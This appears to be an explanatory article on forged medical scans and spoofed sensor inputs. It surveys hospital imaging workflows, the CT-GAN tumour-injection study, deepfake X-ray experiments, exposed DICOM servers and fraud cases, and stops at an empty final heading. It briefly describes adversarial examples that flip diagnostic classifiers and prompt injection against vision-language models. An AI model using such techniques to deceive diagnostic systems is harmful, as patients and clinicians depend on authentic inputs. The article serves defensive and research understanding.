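# Forged and manipulated inputs to medical diagnosis and machine perception

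## What does it mean to take an input as authentic?

Forged and manipulated inputs are images, texts or sensor signals that someone has fabricated or altered to make a doctor, a diagnostic program or a machine with sensors reach a false conclusion. The subject spans medicine, computer security and machine perception, which is the use of software to recognise things in camera images, laser scans and other measurements. For example, an attacker might add a tumour to a stored CT scan, or use laser pulses to make a self-driving car register an obstacle on an empty road. People have long doctored pictures, but generative image models have removed most of the skill and labour needed to forge a scan. These models learn from large numbers of real images how to make new ones or fill in part of an existing one.

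Forged and manipulated inputs succeed because doctors and software normally interpret what an input shows without checking whether it is genuine. This is easiest to see by following an ordinary scan through a hospital.

### The path of a chest CT

A woman with a stubborn cough sees her doctor, who orders a chest CT (computed tomography, in which a computer turns X-ray measurements from many angles into a stack of cross-sections). According to *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*, the order usually supplies her name, record number, date of birth, sex and procedure name to a worklist at the scanner, where the operator selects her by searching, clicking or scanning a barcode. Under IHE's *Scheduled Workflow*, a specification for connecting hospital systems, staff enter each detail only once to keep it consistent from registration to viewing. Before the scan, the technologist uses two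 identifiers to confirm that the woman is the patient selected from the list.

The scanner computes the slices and writes them in DICOM, the standard format and protocol for storing and sending medical images. A DICOM file holds the image and a header that records the patient, time, hospital, machine and orientation of the body. At a workstation, the technologist checks the images for blur and missing anatomy. If the quality is good enough, the images go to the PACS, the hospital system that receives, stores and delivers medical images. The PACS formally takes custody of them, which guards against accidental loss. A mismatch between the header and the hospital's records can delay a study until someone resolves it.

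The study goes from the PACS to a viewer on the radiologist's screen, and perhaps also to a program that marks suspicious spots. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging* sets a minimum peak brightness of 350 candelas per square metre for diagnostic screens, requires their contrast to stay within 10% of a reference curve, and has staff check the labels and the order and orientation of the images. The radiologist reads the name in the header, compares the study with any earlier ones, and reports an 11-millimetre nodule in the right lung. The woman's doctor reads the report and books a biopsy.

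At every hand-over, a person or a system checks the patient's name, the file format or the image quality. None of these checks would catch a nodule that an intruder had added between the scanner and the viewer, because the file would still have the right name, open without an error and look excellent. Hospitals do restrict who can log in, and the college covers security in a companion document, but a login only limits who can reach a file. The radiologist can't use it to tell whether the image on the screen has been altered.

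The header doesn't help much either, since it is text that some program wrote. DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024), an amendment that lets people label images as artificial, warns that a synthetic file may name a scanner model that never produced it and give an X-ray tube voltage although there were no X-rays. The label is optional. Its drafters meant it for training and test data, and they say that "bad actors would ignore this flag".

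### Authenticity, integrity, provenance and truth

Someone who asks whether a scan is "real" could mean any of four properties, and a scan can have one without the others.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authenticity as the property that data "originated from its purported source". The glossary of InterPARES, a research project on digital records, adds freedom from tampering. An authentic input therefore comes from the patient, scene and device that its label names, and nobody has improperly altered it since. Integrity is narrower and means that the data have not changed since a stated moment, though NIST mostly counts only unauthorized changes as violations. Provenance is the record, or in NIST's word the "chronology", of where data came from and what people and programs have done to them. It can be incomplete or wrong. Doctors care about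 truth, meaning whether the patient has what the image appears to show.

Lawyers and historians had come to distinguish truth from authenticity by the end of the nineteenth century, according to the archival scholar Heather MacNeil, whom InterPARES quotes. They judged a record's reliability as a statement of facts by how close the observer had been to the events, and its authenticity by its identity and integrity. Medical images need the same distinction.

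If a technologist selects the wrong patient in the worklist, the scan's integrity is intact, because every pixel is as the scanner produced it. But the scan is not authentic, because it did not come from the patient named in the header. The provenance record is false even though nobody attacked the system, and a real nodule is attributed to the wrong patient. Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida (2024), in *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images*, point out that radiologists identify the patient from the header, so a wrong header can go unnoticed until it affects care. They cite a hospital that misfiled 0.075% of its radiographs, about one in 1,300, and another study that estimated near misses at 0.002%. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* gives a lower bound of 67 wrong-patient errors in 1.7 million examinations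 at a large academic institution, or one in 25,000, despite the two-identifier rule.

Those rates measure somewhat different things, but the spread probably also reflects how hard people looked for mix-ups. After one hospital began photographing patients along with their portable X-rays, staff spotted one mix-up within the first 350 examinations and a second shortly before the 8,000th. Two events are far too few to establish a rate, but one in 4,000 would be about six times the earlier count.

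Suppose a man paints a rash on his arm and photographs it for an online doctor. If the arm, the camera and the time are all as stated and nobody has altered the file, the photograph is authentic even though the rash is fake. Inspecting the file's history won't reveal the deception, because it happened before he took the photograph. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of methods for verifying images and video, make the general point that a valid provenance record can support the chain of custody without establishing that the depicted event took place.

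A digital signature can mislead in a similar way. It is a code, made with a private key, that lets anyone check who signed the data and whether the data have changed since. If an intruder adds the nodule before the hospital's archive signs the file, the signature will still verify, because the false data have not changed since the archive signed them. C2PA (2025), the body behind an open standard for attaching signed provenance records to media files, acknowledges this limit. Software can establish that such a record is well formed, free from tampering and from a trusted signer, but C2PA disclaims any judgment on whether the record's contents are "true".

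Legitimate processing causes the opposite problem. A CT scanner's detectors measure X-ray intensity, and software calculates an image from those measurements. Other programs may then smooth, rescale or compress it. The American College of Radiology accepts irreversible compression, which permanently discards data, provided that the diagnosis does not suffer. A bit-for-bit comparison with the original would reject such an image even though it is authentic. The definition of integrity therefore rules out only "unauthorized" changes, and somebody has to decide which changes are authorized. The US Food and Drug Administration has done this for digital mammograms by forbidding irreversible compression in the images that radiologists use for the final reading.

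A scan is harder to classify as authentic or synthetic when a generative model has cleaned up noise and added detail that the detectors never measured. Jia and colleagues treat an image as synthetic only if a generative step has materially changed the property that matters for the task. On that view, the same clean-up might be harmless in a scan for a broken rib and disqualifying in a search for 4-millimetre nodules. That seems right, but it means that nobody can certify an image as authentic for every purpose.

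### The closed-world assumption

Presuming that a scan is authentic is sensible most of the time. According to the Society of American Archivists' glossary, which InterPARES also quotes, people usually presume that records are authentic and do not ask for proof. The rules of evidence it cites allow this when a record was created in the regular practice of business and there is no overt reason for suspicion. Hospital scans fit that description well. Such a presumption is dropped when a reason for suspicion turns up, and it becomes dangerous if nothing can overturn it.

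In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used a generative model to add and remove lung cancers in CT scans, and fooled both radiologists and software. They end by warning about "closed world assumptions", and write that experts and AI alike can be fooled "if they fully trust their observations". The term comes from logic and databases, where a program treats any fact missing from its records as false. A radiologist who sees a white spot in a lung can explain it as cancer, infection, an old scar or a flaw in the scan. Under a closed world assumption, the radiologist would not consider that someone might have added the spot to the scan.

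Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the consequence exact. In its odds form:

odds of forgery after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | forged) / P(evidence | authentic)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For a yes-or-no test, it follows from the test's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it catches, and its specificity, the share of negative cases it correctly clears. Suppose that one scan in 100,000 is forged (an invented figure), and that a program for spotting forgeries has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. An alarm is then 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 times likelier on a forged scan than on an authentic one. It raises the odds of forgery from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 1,100, so the alarm is still probably false. Now suppose the woman also had a CT at another hospital last week that showed a clean lung. That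 result might be 1,000 times likelier if the new scan is forged than if it is authentic. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds of forgery are now 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%, which is high enough that a doctor would repeat the scan before operating.

If a reader starts by giving forgery zero odds, no evidence, in the image or outside it, can raise those odds, because zero times 90 times 1,000 is still zero. The reader will instead take the evidence as support for whichever explanations remain, either that the tumour grew fast or that the other hospital mixed up its patients. One of the three radiologists in *CT-GAN* noticed some noise at a spot where the team had erased a cancer, but scanners produce noise anyway, so forgery wasn't needed to explain it.

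Human readers probably don't set the prior probability of forgery at zero. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), an announcement from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which 17 radiologists rated the quality of X-rays without knowing the study's true purpose. When the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, 41% brought up AI-generated images on their own. Radiologists don't get that prompt in a normal working day, but some of them were clearly able to think of the possibility. A typical diagnostic classifier comes close to a prior of zero, because it divides its probability between "cancer" and "no cancer" and has no output for forgery. If its developers tested it only on authentic scans, its accuracy figures also assume authentic inputs, so a sensitivity of 95% means that it detected 95% of the real cancers in authentic scans.

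A reader must allow for the possibility that an image is forged, but this alone does little to help them judge whether it is. If a forgery is so good that the image would look the same either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and examining the image does not change the odds of forgery, however suspicious the reader was at the start. Only evidence from outside the image can change those odds.

### Where false inputs enter and whom they mislead

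False inputs differ in where they enter the chain and in whether their maker wants to fool a person, a model or both. The table gives an example of each combination of entry point and main target.

| Point of entry | Aimed at a person | Aimed at a model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sensor | A painted rash, photographed for an online doctor | A sticker that makes a camera system misread a road sign |
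| At the sensor | A false satellite signal that shifts a ship's position on the captain's chart | Laser pulses that a car registers as echoes from an obstacle |
| After the sensor | A nodule added to a stored CT scan | Faint pixel changes that reverse a classifier's answer |
| Fabricated whole | A generated X-ray of a fracture, attached to an injury claim | Generated scans submitted to an automated claims system |

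A forged scan is a medical image that someone has generated entirely or altered to add or remove a finding. The press often calls this a "deepfake". Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it registers as a real measurement. A common target is lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered with a small, computed change so that a model gives a wrong output. Prompt injection targets models that process language, including vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. The attacker places words in the input data, and the model follows them as instructions.

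The point at which a manipulation enters limits which defences can work. If the scanner signs each image, the signature exposes any later change to the file, but it is useless against a painted rash or a false laser echo, which the device records faithfully. The target of the manipulation affects whether anyone is likely to notice it. Faint pixel changes aimed at a classifier leave the scan looking the same to a radiologist, so the two will disagree and somebody may ask why. A good forged scan can mislead both, and RSNA reports that generated X-rays deceived radiologists and AI models alike. Using software to double-check radiologists gives a hospital little protection against such forgeries, because the software analyses the same pixels.

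## Who would falsify a medical input, and has it happened?

Courts have sent people to prison for falsifying X-rays, diagnostic reports and clinic records, and in the proven cases the motive was money. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which someone altered a scan inside a hospital to change a patient's diagnosis. This is probably due in part to access, since a fraudster usually controls the record he falsifies, while someone who wants to mislead a hospital's doctors must first reach a file the hospital holds.

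### Motives and the access they need

Mirsky and colleagues list nine goals that somebody might have for adding or removing a finding, from insurance fraud and falsified research to murder. In their insurance example, a man fakes a car accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to his own scan. He doesn't need to break in anywhere because he supplies the evidence himself. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, describes the same weakness in car and property claims, where insurers pay based on claimants' pictures, which image generators can now fabricate. Mickael Tordjman, who led the X-ray experiment that RSNA announced, sees a similar risk in injury lawsuits, where a plaintiff could submit an image of a fabricated fracture. A clinic that bills for X-rays has even better access than a claimant because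 it produces the images, the reports and the invoices.

A drug company handles the scans from its own trials. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, a 2018 preprint from Harvard and MIT, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues point out that cancer trials often measure success partly by the amount of tumour visible on CT. They cite an estimate that the median cancer drug earns as much as $1.67 billion within four years of approval. If software measured the tumours, a company could alter the scans just enough to shift the result, and checking that each scan came from the right patient would not reveal the change.

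An extortionist has to get into somebody else's archive. In the scheme Mirsky and colleagues describe, he changes a few scans and then demands payment for revealing which ones. He doesn't need to find a particular patient, because a few unidentified forgeries would cast doubt on every scan in the archive. The threat would work best against a hospital without an untouched backup, because a hospital that had one could find the forgeries by comparison.

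Harming a chosen patient takes the most access. The attacker must find that person's scan and change it before the radiologist reads it, which may be minutes after the scanner finishes. Mirsky and colleagues therefore expect such an attacker to plant software that acts when the patient's name appears. An attacker who controls the archive can reach every scan, but one radiologist's computer gives access to only some of them. Staff already have some of this access, and the team cites a report that attributes 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to insiders.

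### The argument from incentives

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, an article in *Science*, argue that health insurance is a likely place for adversarial examples to move from the laboratory into ordinary use. Together with the earlier preprint, their case comes down to this:

1. Insurers increasingly let software approve or refuse payment.
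2. The doctor or hospital that supplies the data earns more from one answer than from the other.
3. Doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes with an eye to what insurers will pay for.
4. So when insurers' software begins to judge notes and images, the suppliers will shape those too.

Insurers and hospitals are already automating claims and billing. Samuel Finlayson, the lead author, wrote in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) that insurers were already using machine learning widely for first decisions on claims. According to CNA's *US insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle*, a news report from March 2026, some insurers now rely more on AI to catch treatments and bills that they consider unwarranted, while hospitals use it to document services with higher-paying codes. The report cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, according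 to which health systems, which supply the data, spent about $1 billion on AI of all kinds in 2025, while payers, which check it, spent about $50 million.

The preprint illustrates the conflict of interest with the case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer had required a model to confirm from a photograph that each procedure was necessary, he would have had a reason to alter the photographs, and he could have altered only those of borderline lesions, on which specialists disagree anyway. Insurers have the opposite incentive. If a rule obliged them to pay for eye surgery whenever a model found diabetic eye disease, they would save money by altering images so that mild cases fell below the threshold.

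Medical billing shows how providers behave when software screens their claims for payment. "Upcoding" means choosing the diagnosis or procedure codes that pay most. Finlayson describes providers who find profitable combinations largely by trial and error, usually without overt fraud, and says that hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing. More recent complaints describe similar behavior, though they remain allegations. CNA quotes the chief executive of Centene, an insurer, who said that in some places emergency patients with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis", a far more serious diagnosis. CNA also reports a Blue Cross Blue Shield estimate that more aggressive, AI-enabled coding may account for $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing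 companies disagree* that the companies that make the billing tools blame the billing system instead.

Insurers have also been accused of falsifying the data they supply. Hughes (2026), in *Independence Blue Cross to pay $22.5M to resolve MA fraud allegations*, reports that one insurer settled claims that it had inflated members' diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public insurance programme for older people. The insurer cited "industry-wide challenges" in applying the rules, and the settlement is not a court finding that the claims were true.

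All this supports the first three steps well. The step from codes to images is a forecast, and readers of the preprint objected that it was unrealistic. One reason to agree with them is that simpler frauds work. Stamford Daily Voice's *Longtime CT eye doctor sentenced for bogus brain scan scheme* describes how a doctor and a diagnostics company used false diagnoses to order hundreds of unnecessary brain scans and bill for them, without needing to alter any images.

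Finlayson conceded in the FAQ that he had found no insurer or regulator using image-reading software to approve anything, and he called attacks on such software hypothetical. But he thought that doctors who would balk at submitting another patient's scan might feel comfortable rotating or rescaling an image, or picking the most favourable of several. He counted these as adversarial attacks because his definition covers any input that someone crafts or selects to sway a model. This makes the forecast more believable, partly because the predicted manipulation is much milder than adding computed noise.

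The preprint also gives a technical reason to alter a scan slightly rather than swap it for another patient's. X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or search its files for a previously submitted copy. A swapped scan risks failing both checks, while a slightly altered scan of the right patient passes the comparison. Image generators have since weakened this reason, because a newly generated scan has no earlier copy to find, although it may still fail to match the patient's earlier images.

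### How exposed are hospital scans?

With a hospital's full permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether they could reach scans inside its radiology department. They covertly connected an interception device to the CT scanner's network link and scanned a medical dummy. The images crossed the network twice, once unencrypted to an internal web viewer and once to the image archive (PACS) over a connection that should have encrypted them, and the data were readable both times. Within ten minutes the team had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members and doctors. The team reported the flaws to the hospital and the PACS supplier. This was a demonstration at one hospital with a dummy as the patient, but it showed that an intruder with brief physical access could intercept images between the scanner and the archive.

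Some imaging systems are open to anyone with an internet connection. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) searched the internet in January 2026 for systems that responded using the DICOM protocol. They found 6,646 and discarded 2,625, or 39%, as probable decoys, monitoring networks and malformed replies. Of the remaining 4,021, all but 42 accepted a connection without credentials. None of those 3,979 used encryption, and 1,551 ran software with known, remotely exploitable flaws.

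For ethical reasons, the team did not try to read or store any records. Its warning that an intruder could insert falsified ones is an inference from how the protocol works, because a system that lets strangers connect will typically let them do everything else. Not every exposed system is a hospital archive. The team could match only 256 to a known PACS product, and many of the others ran open-source code of the kind built into printers, radiology devices and custom servers. However, the team regards its count as a lower bound because it searched only five common network ports from one location.

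Other counts are close. According to HIPAA Journal, Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* found 3,627 exposed DICOM servers in November and December 2025, with a third of them in the United States and only 0.14% using the standard form of encryption. Mirsky and colleagues had found 1,849 with a quick search for their 2019 paper. The methods differ too much to establish a trend, but there's no sign that the problem is going away. Imaging Technology News' *European Cybersecurity Firm Finds 1+ Million Healthcare Devices, Systems Exposed Online* (2025) reports 1.2 million, but that figure covers more than 70 types of device and system, including blood-test equipment and hospital management software.

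Notifying the owners helped little. Yaben and colleagues warned those responsible after checking the systems in April, then checked again in May. Fewer than 5% of the changes between the two checks were real improvements, and the team couldn't tell whether its warnings had caused these. About half of the systems reached in January had already stopped responding by April, and the team attributes this mainly to temporary installations and changed addresses.

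The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also warns about flaws in the software. Its *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* list includes seven notices about medical imaging products between 20 March and 17 July 2025. WaterISAC's *CISA ICS Advisories, Additional Alerts, Updates, and Bulletins* (2026) lists two more that CISA published on a single day in June 2026, one for a DICOM networking library and one for an image viewer. These notices report flaws that someone could exploit, which does not mean that anyone has.

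The same distinction applies to a warning about bedside monitors, which show a patient's heartbeat, blood pressure and temperature. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) told hospitals that an unauthorized person could take control of two models and corrupt their data. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) added that staff might respond wrongly to the vital signs on a malfunctioning monitor. Researchers at the security company Claroty disputed the word "backdoor" and blamed insecure design, but agreed that the risk was serious, according to SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings*. The FDA knew of no incidents or injuries. It advised staff to look for mismatches between the display and the patient's condition. The manufacturer's eventual patch removed the monitors' networking.

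### Proven cases and unproven claims

The clearest proven case of someone using false medical images is that of Thomas O'Lear, who ran a portable X-ray company serving nursing homes in Ohio. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *President of Radiology Services Company Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* (2022), he billed public insurance programmes for thousands of X-ray services his company never provided, including about 151 dated after the patients had died, and received about $2 million. When one insurer audited him, he forged order forms and radiology reports and falsified X-ray images to match. Investigators found that he had repeatedly used the same image, sometimes for different patients.

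O'Lear was caught by the kind of repetition that, according to Finlayson's preprint, would expose substituted images. But he also submitted blatantly false images, so the moral hesitation that Finlayson expects of most doctors does not restrain everyone. An image generator would have let him avoid the repetition, but it would not have hidden the bills for X-rays dated after patients had died.

Other convictions involve documents. InsuranceNewsNet's *Morris County, New Jersey, Husband and Wife Sentenced to Prison* reports that Kirtish and Nita Patel, who owned a mobile testing company, each received more than six years in prison. They had collected more than $4.8 million for diagnostic tests and reports that no licensed physician had interpreted. In Arizona, a clinic's office manager wrote up physical therapy visits that never happened and used them to support his own claim after a car accident.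 Insurers paid at least $45,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Medical employee sentenced to prison for insurance fraud, impersonating doctor*.

Fraud committed for money can still cause deaths. *Death by Health Care Fraud*, in Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS, describes a mobile X-ray provider who received ten years in prison for health care fraud that resulted in death. The appeals court held that prosecutors need only link the death to the scheme as a whole, not to a particular false bill.

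It is less clear whether fraudsters now use AI to forge medical evidence on any scale. RecentlyHeard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes* quotes Kurt Spear, who heads financial investigations at the insurer Highmark, as saying that his company is "starting to see" AI-assisted fraud. Highmark is adding a tool that looks for anomalies in medical images. The article also reports that neither the health organisation UPMC nor the agency that runs Pennsylvania's Medicaid programme has seen a significant number of AI-generated attempts. Software companies are selling defences anyway. Help Net Security's *Codoxo’s Deepfake Detection identifies AI-generated medical records for health plans* (2026) announces a product that US health plans are deploying to check records and diagnostic images, but gives no example of a forged scan it caught.

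Evidence from other kinds of insurance is stronger. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026) reports that the British insurer Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. Aviva says that some fraudsters use AI to fake accident scenes and alter documents, but the total covers suspect claims of every kind, and the AI examples mostly involve vehicles and paperwork.

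### Why an altered scan could go unnoticed

Investigators often uncover billing fraud because it contradicts something outside the medical record. O'Lear's invoices conflicted with dates of death and hospital stays. Spear says some of his best leads come from members who receive a letter about care they never had. A patient whose scan an intruder has altered would notice no such discrepancy, because she had the scan on the right day at the right hospital and the bill is correct.

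The medical consequences of tampering would also look ordinary. If an intruder adds a suspicious spot to a scan and a surgeon removes healthy tissue, doctors can assume it was a false alarm. If an intruder erases a tumour that is found a year later, they will probably assume that the radiologist missed it or that it grew quickly. Specialists disagree about difficult scans even without tampering, so one odd reading would rarely prompt a forensic investigation. If the hospital kept no independent copy made when the scan was taken, investigators might have nothing to compare with the altered file.

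Watching for intruders has not answered the question either. Yaben and colleagues ran decoy imaging servers for 324 days and found that most visitors who sent a valid test message went no further. Few people may want medical images, or skilled intruders may have recognised the decoys, which were easy to identify, and left.

The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence about secret attacks on individual patients, since the public record might look much the same after a few attacks as after none. It is stronger evidence about extortion, because an extortionist has to tell the hospital what he has done, although the hospital might pay and keep quiet. Finlayson doubts that many people would want to hurt patients this way. He points out that by 2019 researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, yet few people seemed motivated to do it.

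## Can radiologists recognise forged scans?

Radiologists who aren't looking for forgeries rarely notice good ones. When warned, they catch more but also start to reject authentic images. The experiment closest to an attack inside a hospital is probably still the 2019 CT-GAN study, in which radiologists diagnosed complete chest CTs with added or erased cancers.

### How a network fills in part of a lung

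Mirsky and colleagues made their forgeries with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator classifies its images as real, and adjusts the discriminator to distinguish those images from real ones.

To train CT-GAN, software takes a small cube of lung tissue from a real scan and blanks out the middle. The generator fills the gap using the tissue around it as a guide. The discriminator then classifies the filling as original or generated, given the same surroundings. A filling that clashes with its surroundings is easy to detect, so the generator learns over many rounds to avoid such clashes. For instance, a nodule near the lung wall should attach to it as a real one would.

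The team trained one GAN only on cubes that contained large nodules, so it puts a nodule into any gap. The team trained a second GAN on cubes with no nodules or only tiny, benign ones, so it replaces a cancer with tissue that looks healthy.

The team worked on small cubes partly because GANs at the time could handle only about 2 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), while a lung CT can contain more than 157 million. Using small cubes also helps a forger, because everything outside the cube remains the patient's real anatomy, as recorded by the hospital's scanner.

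Simply pasting a nodule from another patient into a scan did not fool a radiologist. The team used software to do this to ten healthy scans, mixed them with ten scans of real cancers, and asked one radiologist to sort the real from the fake. The radiologist took about two hours and caught all ten forgeries, whose pasted nodules cut through airways or had a different grain from the surrounding tissue. The radiologist also called three of the ten real cancers fake.

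### Diagnosis without a warning

The main experiment used three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, and a screening model that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer. The radiologists first read scans blind, without knowing that some might be forged. Each radiologist diagnosed 80 scans, averaging 224 slices, and spent about ten minutes on each scan. The table gives the results by patient.

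| Scans | Number | Three radiologists | Screening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, no cancer | 10 | 30 of 30 readings "clear" | 10 of 10 "clear" |
| Untouched, with cancer | 10 | 29 of 30 "cancer" | 10 of 10 "cancer" |
| Cancer injected | 30 | 89 of 90 "cancer" | 30 of 30 "cancer" |
| Cancer removed | 30 | 81 of 90 "clear" | 26 of 30 "clear" |

The radiologists made one error in 60 readings of untouched scans, so a lack of skill can't explain their errors on the altered ones. They agreed that a third of the injected cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all needed some follow-up. The more experienced the radiologist, the more malignant the injected cancers seemed, although with only three readers this could easily reflect personal habits.

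Only one of the radiologists reported anything abnormal, and that was noise. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that this may be "inattentional blindness", in which people searching for one thing miss something else that is obvious. If so, telling radiologists what to look for should help a good deal.

### Diagnosis with a warning

The team tested this with open reading, in which readers know about the forgeries. The same radiologists received 20 more scans, five of each kind, and had to say which nodules were real, which were fake, and where one had been removed.

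The final version of the paper, which Mirsky and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2019, contains two sets of figures for this trial. According to the introduction, the warned radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with injected cancers and 87% of those with removed cancers. In the results section, the attack's success rates are 70% for injection and 90% for removal.

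The two sets of figures may differ because one counts the screening model as a fourth reader. Three radiologists reading five scans of each kind make 15 readings, and 60% and 87% correspond to 9 and 13 errors. Adding a model that was wrong on all five scans of each kind brings the errors to 14 and 18 out of 20, or 70% and 90%. The lower figures would then describe the radiologists alone, making them the better measure of a warning's effect, since a screening model cannot be warned.

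When the model is added in the same way, the introduction's blind-reading figures of 99% and 94% become the 99.2% and 95.8% in the results section. But 94% of the removals would be 85 of 90 readings, and the results table lists 81, or 90%. The team also writes that the model misdiagnosed every patient with a tampered scan, but the table shows that it still found cancer in four of the 30 scans with removals. The paper explains neither discrepancy. The table's counts are probably safer to use.

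On those counts, the warning reduced the success rate of injected cancers from 99% to 60%, but that of removals only from 90% to 87%. The radiologists suspected a removal in 2 of 30 judgements at places where the team had erased a nodule, and in 5 of 23 at places where it had erased nothing. They therefore suspected removals more often where there had been none, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

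Removals are probably harder to find because they leave less to examine. A radiologist who doubts a nodule can check its edges and grain, but a removal leaves only ordinary-looking lung, with no reason to examine one part more than another. *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025) describes a brain MRI experiment whose results are consistent with this. In it, 16 radiologists rated 180 images for realness on a five-point scale. Thirty were authentic scans without disease, and the rest came from five AI methods for producing healthy-looking brains. The authentic images scored only marginally higher than the generated ones.

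The open trial included only 15 readings of injected scans. Even if they had all been independent, which they weren't, a 60% success rate would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 80%. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed so closely (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But that figure measures agreement about diagnoses, and the radiologists did differ about forgery. One of them made the only two correct identifications of removed cancers and also noticed a pattern that gave away several injected ones.

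The radiologists had little confidence in their answers. The team concludes that a radiologist so likely to be wrong might choose not to report a suspicion.

### X-rays generated from scratch

In 2019, forging a scan took a team that could train its own neural networks, but by 2025 anyone could ask a chatbot for an X-ray. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, published in the journal *Radiology*, Tordjman and his colleagues (2026) tested how convincing such images are to radiologists. The 17 participants worked at 12 centres in six countries and had between 0 and 40 years of experience.

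The experiment had three phases and used 264 X-rays, half of them generated:

1. The radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and gave diagnoses, without knowing the purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated 77 of the images.
2. The researchers revealed the purpose, and the radiologists sorted the X-rays into real and generated.
3. They did the same with 110 chest X-rays, 55 of which came from RoentGen, a model that Stanford researchers built to generate such images.

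After the warning, the radiologists were right 75% of the time on the GPT-4o set and 70% on the RoentGen set, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the two sets could be chance, so a general chatbot's images were about as hard to recognise as those from a specialised medical model. According to RSNA, individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% on the GPT-4o set and from 62% to 78% on the RoentGen set.

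Press reports often misstate another number from this study. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots*, for example, reports that unwarned radiologists identified fake images correctly "only 41% of the time". The 41% is actually the share of radiologists (seven of 17) who brought up AI-generated images on their own. So it is also wrong to say that the warning raised accuracy from 41% to 75%. The 75% is the share of correct answers after the warning, and nobody measured how many images the radiologists would have called fake before it.

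The diagnoses from the first phase may matter more to a fraudster. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports that they were about 92% accurate on both real and generated X-rays, so a generated image of a fracture usually led to a diagnosis of a fracture.

### Visual signs of a forgery

Tordjman told RSNA that generated medical images "often look too perfect", with unnaturally straight spines, overly symmetrical lungs and overly uniform blood vessels. Fractures look clean and often appear on only one side of the bone. In *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026), the signs radiologists mentioned most often were overly smooth bones with an outer layer of even thickness (47% of cases), uniform grain (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%).

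Most of these signs appear because the generator has to invent a whole body. A forger can avoid many of them by starting from a real X-ray. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, which tested two newer models, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They took 320 real chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. Both models used the written findings for each X-ray to generate one image from text alone and another by adding the findings to a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age.

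Four radiologists looked at the resulting 1,280 synthetic and 320 real X-rays one at a time. They caught 56% of the images made from text but only 34% of those based on a real X-ray, and only 30% of the latter when the OpenAI model had made them. An altered X-ray keeps the ribs, grain and contrast of the original, so the model only has to get the disease right, an advantage CT-GAN also had.

The radiologists were best at spotting fake collapsed lungs, perhaps because the fine line at the lung's edge is hard to draw, though Wang and colleagues did not record why the radiologists suspected an image.

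The altered X-rays contained visible flaws, but radiologists overlooked some of them without a real image for comparison. The researchers took the altered X-rays that each radiologist had missed, placed each one beside a real X-ray of the same disease, and asked which was synthetic. The radiologists chose correctly 79% of the time for the OpenAI model's images and 84% for Google's, where guessing would have given 50%. One reader reached 98%. The researchers point out that a matched real image is usually unavailable in routine work.

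The signs also change with the technology. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025), gastroenterologists recognised nearly every picture from CycleGAN, an older generator, as fake. They judged more than three-quarters of the pictures from newer diffusion models to be real or "augmented" (real but modified by software). A checklist of flaws is therefore likely to become outdated quickly. Some signs also occur in authentic images, because ordinary noise reduction smooths bones too.

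### Does experience help?

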